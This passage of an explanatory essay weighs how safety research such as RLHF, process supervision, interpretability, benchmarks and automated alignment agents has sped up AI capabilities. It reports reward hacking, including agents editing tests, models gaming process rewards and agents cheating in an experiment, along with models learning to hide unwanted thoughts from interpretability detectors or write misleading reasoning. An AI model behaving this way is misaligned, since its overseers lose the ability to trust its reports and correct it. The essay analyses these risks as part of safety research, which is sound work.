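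Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so they overstate the effect of early RLHF research. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. If there was an even chance that OpenAI would have had RLHF by 2022 without the safety researchers' work, their expected contribution falls to two to four weeks. Christiano's figure would fall much further, since he thinks ChatGPT would have done nearly as well without RLHF. All these numbers rest on informed guesses, but even the critic's estimate comes to weeks or months rather than years.

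### What the verdict depends on

In the exchange where he estimated the side effects of safety research, Christiano also suggested a way to score a piece of work:

net value = safety progress − *X* × acceleration

*X* is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. People who agree on how much acceleration RLHF caused can still disagree about whether RLHF was good on balance, because they can disagree about *X* or about how much safety progress RLHF produced.

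How much early work on RLHF accelerated AI capabilities depends on when others would have developed the method without it. One commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most science has its effect by making things happen sooner, so the question is how much sooner the benefits and harms arrived. They can arrive at different times. Suppose safety researchers had RLHF working in 2019 and companies had no commercial use for it until 2022. If companies would have developed their own version by 2022 anyway, the early work gave safety researchers three extra years with the method and brought no product forward. If companies would have needed until 2023, it also brought products forward by a year.

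Christiano believes the first of these is closer to what happened. The earlier papers on learning from human preferences support his view, since the basic idea was available to anyone. But almost everyone using RLHF at scale by early 2023 had some connection to the original researchers, which is evidence against it. The method was public by then, so nobody can observe how long an independent team would have taken to develop it.

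*X* depends partly on whether it was good for the public and the large technology companies to notice AI sooner. Christiano argues that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that investment would then have grown faster from a lower starting point. He also expects most effective safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, so he prefers gradual progress that everyone can see. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

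Habryka was more worried about the number of companies that ChatGPT drew in. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading laboratories at the time, and expected regulation to be harder with both of them racing. Another commenter thought regulation might become easier, because large companies often favour rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and because a public alarmed by sudden advances might support regulation. If early attention was good on balance, *X* could be negative, and ChatGPT's acceleration would count in favour of the research that led to it.

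How much safety progress RLHF made depends on whether it helps with systems whose work people can't evaluate. If people can't tell good answers from bad ones, the method can reward bad ones. InstructGPT had a mild form of this problem. When given a question about what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it gave the answer that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged so much partly because they had told contractors to reward modest answers. That mistake is easy to spot, but a rater who approves a long computer program with a hidden flaw may never find out, and training would then reward the model for producing more programs like it.

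Christiano accepts that some bad outputs look fine, and that a model might behave well only until it can do harm without being stopped. He writes that if training on human judgements can't be made to work for advanced systems, most of the benefits of RLHF aren't real, which would be a powerful argument against it. He thinks the approach can probably be improved enough by having AI systems help the human judges and by deliberately trying to provoke failures during training. He also sees RLHF as a way to produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers, which researchers can study.

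The disagreement over the size of the acceleration may matter least. Someone who expects human judgement to fail for advanced AI would see little safety benefit from RLHF to offset even two weeks of acceleration, while someone who expects improved versions of RLHF to work could accept several months.

### RLHF and its successors since 2023

Later methods kept the human comparisons and changed what developers do with them. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It uses the same pairwise loss as before, but in place of each reward it puts

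*β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

which is the drift penalty from RLHF. Training with this loss makes preferred answers more likely, relative to the original model, than rejected ones. Identity Policy Optimization also learns directly from pairs, but doesn't assume that a reward score explains people's choices. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization doesn't need pairs at all, only a label for each answer as desirable or undesirable.

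Bengio and colleagues report that developers still use RLHF, along with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no human preferences. Training with verifiable rewards has played a large part in recent progress in mathematics and programming.

Continued use of RLHF doesn't settle the dispute over its early development. Habryka would expect developers to keep a method with so much commercial value, and Christiano would expect them to have found such a method anyway. DPO gives Christiano some support because it shows that RLHF has workable substitutes, but DPO's inventors started from the RLHF literature and might not have found it otherwise.

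Much of the recent growth in raw ability seems to have come from training with verifiable rewards rather than human feedback, which makes RLHF look less important to capabilities than it did in early 2023. But the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models had to build a lot of infrastructure for training them at scale. If that experience helped developers adopt verifiable rewards sooner, the early safety work contributed to capabilities in a way that neither Christiano nor Habryka counted in 2023.

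## How other kinds of safety research affect capabilities

RLHF is unusual because it became part of a famous product. Other areas of safety research can also raise capabilities, but in different ways, and there is much less agreement about whether they have.

### Process supervision

Training with verifiable rewards usually checks only a model's final answer, an approach called outcome supervision. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning and still earn the reward. Process supervision instead gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. It is appealing for safety because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. It could also raise capabilities, because feedback on each step shows where a failed solution went wrong.

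Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested this at OpenAI with a model built from GPT-4. The model wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. OpenAI then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score a whole solution:

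score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

A solution's score is the product of each step's chance of being correct, so a four-step solution scores 0.81 if every step has a 95% chance. If the chance for one step falls to 20%, the score falls to 0.17. The other reward model was trained with outcome supervision, so its training data showed only whether each solution ended in the right answer.

Each reward model ranked many solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process-supervised model's top-ranked solution had the correct answer 78.2% of the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%, and lists the technique as a way to make existing models more capable. Process supervision also did better on 234 questions from recently released exams in physics, chemistry and mathematics, scoring 72.9%, compared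 with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

These figures aren't fully comparable because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of supervision used the same solutions and the large reward model provided the labels instead of humans. Process supervision still performed better at every dataset size. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the methods on school mathematics, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of feedback used in that study.

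Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because the safer method also performed better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) limits the claim to "at least in the math domain". The claim also covers only performance. Development cost more because people had to check the steps, while a computer can check final answers. The experiments tested whether the method improved capability, but not whether it was safer. A LessWrong post with the same title objects that they apply the method to safety only by analogy.

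The experiment also used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions. Later attempts to train models to earn high scores from such reward models often failed. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's process reward kept rising while its success at the task peaked and then fell. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one model learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that its reward model scored highly.

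The Chinese developer DeepSeek abandoned process reward models early in its work on R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons: it is hard to define a step or judge whether one is correct, and using a learned judge encourages reward hacking. For its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Process supervision was therefore not necessary for a large gain in mathematical ability.

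DeepSeek later returned to judging the reasoning itself, because a final answer can't show whether a proof is valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full marks by guessing the right score and inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check that the faults were real. They then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work, with this reward:

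reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

To get better proofs, Shao and colleagues rewarded a model partly for assessing its own proofs honestly. The model gets 0 for a worthless proof that it calls perfect, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose failings it describes accurately, and 1 for a correct proof that it recognises as correct. A safety researcher might well have proposed rewarding this kind of honesty.

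The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation as well as better training. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

There is therefore good evidence that the method improves models' mathematical ability, although the gain depends on how developers use it. The safety benefit is less certain than it seemed in 2023. According to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI now aims not to grade its models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because a model could learn to produce misleading reasoning that earns a good grade.

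### Interpretability

Interpretability could raise capabilities in two ways. Engineers who know which internal mechanisms are useful can build them into new designs, and researchers who can read a model's internal state can use what they find as a training signal.

The best-known example of the first involves induction heads, small mechanisms inside a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2022 that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

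Fu, Dao and colleagues used this idea in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) while looking for an alternative to the Transformer, the standard design for language models. Transformers use attention, which compares all the words in a text with one another, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. State space models carry forward a running summary instead. Their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but they had been worse at language. Fu and colleagues tested two of these models on an induction-head task and a related memory task, and both models did poorly.

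They concluded that the models were bad at remembering particular words and comparing words across a text. Their new design, H3, added a component that stores recent words, another that keeps information for longer, and multiplication steps that compare words. The last row of the table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| | S4D (older) | Gated State Spaces (older) | H3 | Attention |
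|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction-head task | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Perplexity on web text | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because Fu and colleagues say that these tasks motivated H3's design and cite Olsson's work on them. How much the influence mattered is less clear. Adding two attention layers to H3 lowered its perplexity to 19.6, better than the Transformer's, but adding two to Gated State Spaces lowered its perplexity to 19.8, so most of the hybrid's advantage could be had without H3's design. Still, Tri Dao and Albert Gu built on H3 in Mamba (2023), a well-known alternative to the Transformer.

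The second route is newer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trains models using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes as the reward in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire's summary reports fewer hallucinations, no unwanted effects elsewhere, and a probe that still worked as a monitor afterwards. These are the company's claims about its own method.

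Fewer false statements would make a model both safer and easier to sell. Using probes on other tasks could have a larger effect on capabilities. Much of what people want from AI is too open-ended for verifiable rewards. If a probe could supply a reliable reward for such work, developers could use reinforcement learning in many more areas. Goodfire's *Intentional design* similarly proposes using interpretability to guide training, which in its present form it compares to a very expensive lottery ticket.

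Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to use interpretability tools in training. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes the usual fear that if developers penalise bad thoughts that a detector finds, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. The developers would then have a better-behaved model but no reliable way to check it. A possible reply is that Goodfire breaks each training update into meaningful parts and chooses which to apply, instead of penalising whatever a detector finds. The post leaves open whether this avoids the problem.

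In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath accept that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. The probe still worked after training, which is some evidence that training doesn't necessarily make a detector unreliable right away, but a frontier developer would probably train for much longer.

### Evaluations

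Evaluations affect capabilities only through what developers do with the results, because measuring a system doesn't change it. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and attract large research efforts. A developer can try several training methods and keep the one that scores best on a difficult test. Tests with answers that a computer can check are especially convenient, because the same check can serve as a reward in training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that science benchmarks and training with verifiable rewards use the same criterion, whether the final answer matches the expected one.

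FrontierMath shows how a test meant to measure AI progress can become a target for developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released this set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. It measures capabilities, not safety, but people concerned about AI risk use such tests to judge how soon dangerous abilities might arrive. At release, the leading models could solve about 2% of the problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

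In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set, and said it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote them. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics questioned the o3 score and objected that people might have helped to build AI when they thought they were helping to measure it. The agreement didn't fully address these objections, because a developer can use the score to decide which version of a model to develop further without ever training on the problems.

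Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between these results, Epoch corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

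FrontierMath probably didn't cause much of this rise. Mathematics already suited training with verifiable rewards, and developers had other tests to aim at. DeepSeek had no comparable arrangement with Epoch, yet its model, described by Shao and colleagues, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI presumably paid for the FrontierMath problems because it expected them to be useful, so they may have sped up its progress somewhat, but nobody has compared that progress with what it would have achieved without them. If OpenAI's models scored higher on the problems it could see than on the held-out ones, that would suggest tuning to the test, but it wouldn't show that the test had sped up mathematical ability in general.

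### Fixing reward hacking

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program that is failing its tests, and the agent edits the tests so that they pass. The company has reason to want this behavior fixed because its program is still broken. A safety researcher does too, because the agent pursued its score instead of what the company wanted.

Reward hacking also limits how long developers can train a model. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to hacking. A reward harder to exploit would let a developer train for longer and perhaps get a more capable model.

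Preventing a reward hack can also preserve a model's capabilities. *Stop Summation* (2025) examined hacking in models trained with process rewards, which score an answer step by step. One way of calculating the reward penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into a single enormous step, which made step-by-step scoring pointless. The researchers avoided this by calculating the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) instead of each step. The model also learned to give answers with no reasoning steps at all, which they fixed by adding verifiable rewards, so that part of the score depended on getting the right answer. The balance between the two kinds of reward mattered. When the researchers doubled the process rewards in a model with 7 billion parameters, training collapsed at training step 365 and accuracy fell sharply.

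Some fixes replace one reward hack with another. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the model that learned to give empty answers stopped when the researchers trained its reward model on different labels, but it then learned to write its whole solution as one long step. The pattern of a checker's mistakes may matter more than their number, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites work arguing that models can tolerate noise in a checker, and other work in which systematic errors affected training in ways that the error rate didn't predict.

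Much of this research comes from people trying to make models reason better. They would probably have worked on reward hacking without encouragement from safety researchers, so safety work may have had little counterfactual effect here. Companies also have the strongest commercial motive to fix faults that customers notice. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that agents found more complex and less detectable hacks as training scaled up. Customers won't ask for fixes to hacks they never discover, which leaves the most worrying cases to people with a safety motive.

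### Robustness and the removal of knowledge

An adversarially robust system keeps working when someone designs an input to make it fail. In image recognition, the attacker may change each pixel so slightly that a person sees no difference. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging change and trains the model on it:

min over *θ* of the average of [max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)]

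Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *L* measures the model's error. The attacker chooses *δ*, within a fixed limit, to make the error as large as possible, and the developer chooses *θ* to make that worst-case error as small as possible.

Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It raised accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Each training step also took several times as much computation, because the developer had to find the attacks first. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, cite other methods that made models more robust without necessarily raising their general capabilities.

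Developers can put much of a language model's protection in separate software. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block attempts to get dangerous information from its model. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They did not change the model's abilities, but they raised the computing cost of running it by 23.7% and caused it to refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests.

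Removing dangerous knowledge changes the model itself. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to lose information useful for making weapons. Its score on hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, the training gave little protection against anyone able to modify the model. Other researchers later recovered much of the missing knowledge with a little further training.

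Filtering the training data seems to work better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models trained on filtered data resisted much more of this retraining, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

Even making a model's reasoning easier to read can reduce its performance. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred reasoning in one language, which would also be easier for someone monitoring the model to follow.

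The table ranks the areas by how strong the evidence is that their methods or findings have raised capabilities. A low rank doesn't mean the effect is small, since few researchers have tried to measure the influence of an evaluation or an interpretability paper.

| Rank | Area | Main evidence | Measured effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process supervision | Comparison of both methods on the same solutions, supported by results on new exams | Better choice of mathematical solutions, but hacking when some researchers trained models on the rewards |
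| 2 | Fixing reward hacking | Training runs in which accuracy fell as models exploited the reward | Avoids a loss of accuracy, though much of the work had no safety motive |
| 3 | Interpretability | Induction-head tasks that motivated H3 | Better state space models, with no measured effect on frontier models |
| 4 | Evaluations | OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and access to its problems | None measured, because there is no comparison without the test |
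| 5= | Adversarial robustness | Accuracy and running costs before and after protection | No gain, and a loss of 7.9 points on ordinary images in one experiment |
| 5= | Removal of dangerous knowledge | Test scores before and after removal | No gain, and a loss of 1 point in general knowledge in one experiment |

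## Whether safety research needs frontier models

Safety researchers often need capable models to work on. Lightman and colleagues tested process supervision on a model built from GPT-4, which outside researchers couldn't retrain at the time. Some developers cite this need as a reason to build frontier models themselves. Researchers have also recently begun using capable models to do safety research.

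### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for doing safety research on frontier models. The company thinks that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with systems close to human level, and that researchers can't make much progress on them without such systems. It also says that some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles. Anthropic thinks researchers also need to learn how their methods behave as models grow. If future models are very dangerous, it expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

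Outsiders can use many models through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. Anthropic says this access isn't enough for interpretability, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so it has to develop models itself. It also wants an organisation that can quickly put new safety research into real systems. For these reasons, it argues that a developer that cares about safety should stay at or near the frontier.

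Anthropic admits that safety-motivated research on frontier models involves a difficult trade-off, because it could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company can therefore study a frontier model without selling it, but Anthropic did so for only about a year.

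### Which research needs the newest models

Christiano's experience supports the claim about methods, since debate needed much larger models than he had expected. But a method can need a model above some level of ability without needing the best model of its time.

Some safety research is better done on weaker models. Anthropic proposes training traits such as deception into small models on purpose, so that researchers can study these traits before they appear in dangerous systems. It says it doesn't plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

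Small models can also show many of the failures that worry safety researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reduced deception, power seeking and eight other failures in published models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though these were also far from the frontier. The case for frontier access is strongest for failures that have no tests yet. Chen and colleagues warn that such failures exist, because some are new at the frontier and others were too minor in weaker models to measure.

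If published models reach the level of today's frontier in a year, outside researchers can do the same work a year late. That delay may be acceptable for a fault that becomes dangerous gradually, but it is much less acceptable for one that could cause serious harm in the first model to have it.

### Whether outside access would be enough

| Access | What researchers can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
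| API | Test behaviour and look for ways past safeguards | Little or no view of the model's internal activity |
| Published weights | Read internal activity and retrain the model | Excludes models whose developers keep the weights private |
| Work inside a developer | Examine unreleased models and internal records | The developer decides what outsiders can see and publish |
| Building the model | All of the above | High cost, and possibly faster progress in capabilities |

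Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) can do the interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that Anthropic says an API doesn't allow. Publishing a model's weights therefore removes the technical limits Anthropic describes for research on that model, but it doesn't help researchers study dangers found only in a more capable private model.

Developers could also let outsiders study their frontier models. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Anthropic goes further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it promises to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

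This weakens the claim that a safety researcher has to work for a company that builds its own models. However, METR was studying the pace of development, which requires less access than retraining a model or examining its internal activity. Outsiders also depend on the developer's permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

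Somebody has to build a frontier model before anyone can study it, but it doesn't have to be the company with the strongest safety motive. The case for a safety-minded company building one is strongest if other developers would refuse outside researchers the access they need.

The argument also sets no clear limit on capabilities research. *The Checklist*, which describes Anthropic's safety plans, says that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. It lists several things that could go wrong, including too little computing power, a failed pre-training run and missing "a bunch of smaller improvements" to methods. By this reasoning, almost any research that keeps the company competitive could count as supporting safety.

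Whether frontier work is worth its risks depends partly on how hard alignment is. Anthropic considers three possibilities. If alignment is easy, Anthropic's safety work matters less because catastrophe is unlikely anyway. If alignment is hard but possible, the work could matter most. If alignment is impossible, nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI, and the research is useful mainly as evidence for stopping. Anthropic acknowledges that an impossible problem might look easy until very powerful systems exist. A developer that relies on frontier experiments to find out whether alignment is possible could therefore learn the answer only after helping to build those systems.

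### From OpenAI's plans to automated researchers

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed building an AI system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people could, with people spending more of their time reviewing its work. OpenAI preferred this to looking for an alignment method that worked for systems of any ability, which it thought would be very difficult to find. The plan assumed that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce. OpenAI also expected that a system with human-level ability in only the relevant fields would be easier to align than a more general one.

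The plan to use AI systems to help with alignment included the caveat that the least capable system able to help might already be too dangerous to use without solving alignment first. In that case, the plan wouldn't help much.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made the plan more specific. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. To check its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

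OpenAI now has a broader version of this goal. It aims to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, one at a time.

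| Failure | What the model does | Model the agents trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request worded to get past its safeguards | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
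| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
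| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and used them to choose what to try next. They couldn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

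The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The evaluator combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Closing half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.33. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, so the agents were looking for safety gains with little measurable alignment tax.

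For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also did better in almost all tests with Petri, an automated tool that holds conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace Anthropic's usual alignment training.

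### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. The ideas covered seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

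The agents had a large advantage because they could test a method and revise it, while the humans had to submit an idea without seeing any results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of it was probably luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and researchers at frontier developers might produce better ideas with more time and resources.

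The result still matters because of the difference in cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a human. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, while eight hours of one person's time would cost $1,200. The agents' figures leave out the chips used for training, but the agents could clearly try many more ideas for the same money.

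Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, but they may still have needed human research, because they all began with the published literature and often stayed close to it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the same existing approach.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The experiment relied on benchmarks to decide what worked, so it offers much less support for automating research that people find hard to judge, which is where OpenAI's original plan most needed help.

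### Whether capabilities research benefits more

A developer could use the same agents and training process to improve capabilities by replacing the safety benchmarks with programming tests. AI systems' general research skills are improving too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve 15 months later.

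Capabilities research may benefit more because its results are often easier to check. Chen and colleagues expect some serious alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days, so studying them would take many long, expensive runs. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities. Leike acknowledged a similar problem in 2022, noting that empirical alignment research takes much the same day-to-day work as other machine-learning research.

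AI could cause problems even if it speeds up safety and capabilities research equally. If it doubled the pace of both, governments would have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability, and so would the people who check the safety research.

### How much research AI already leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI does the work entirely on its own). At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least level 3, where AI does large pieces of work under close direction, and none had reached level 5.

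Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The ratings therefore depend on the judgement of the company's own models. They also measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes.

That autumn, Anthropic itself estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its document on the safety and abilities of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 times in a similar document on Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae. It didn't claim a doubling in either estimate.

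METR's November estimate was higher, partly because it included unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of this figure. It was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

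METR based the estimate largely on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Staff told METR that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions about risk from a staff survey with problems in its sample size and questions.

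No comparable figure exists for safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Computing power is a rough measure of research effort. Raj reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July. The share was higher, about 12%, within the research that AI drove, but most of that computing power still went to other work. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

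### Waiting for capable assistants

Critics of OpenAI's plan object that a developer has to keep advancing capabilities until it has a useful research assistant, and that this assistant could then advance capabilities too. Competition and commercial pressure would encourage developers to use it for both safety and capabilities research. These critics think waiting for AI to help with safety would let capabilities get too far ahead before safety work has properly begun.

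One reply is that developers could pause once they had useful assistants and direct the assistants' work to safety. Anthropic's 2023 document suggested something similar: halting AI progress to concentrate on safety research if alignment proved close to impossible. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that alignment research could keep up, Verdict reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company also thought that a pause by one developer would only change who led, so it wanted a way for several developers in different countries to verify that the others were holding back too.

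A pause would have to begin after AI systems became useful for safety research but before they became too dangerous to use for it. The time between those two points could be short. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that current models can already help with well-understood failures, so developers could start on those without waiting for stronger models.

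If Anthropic moved all the computing power behind its AI-driven research to safety, safety would get about eight times as much as it did in July, when its share was 12%. Safety research probably wouldn't speed up as much, because people would still have to check the results. The Next Web reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

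## Measuring how far safety and capabilities move together

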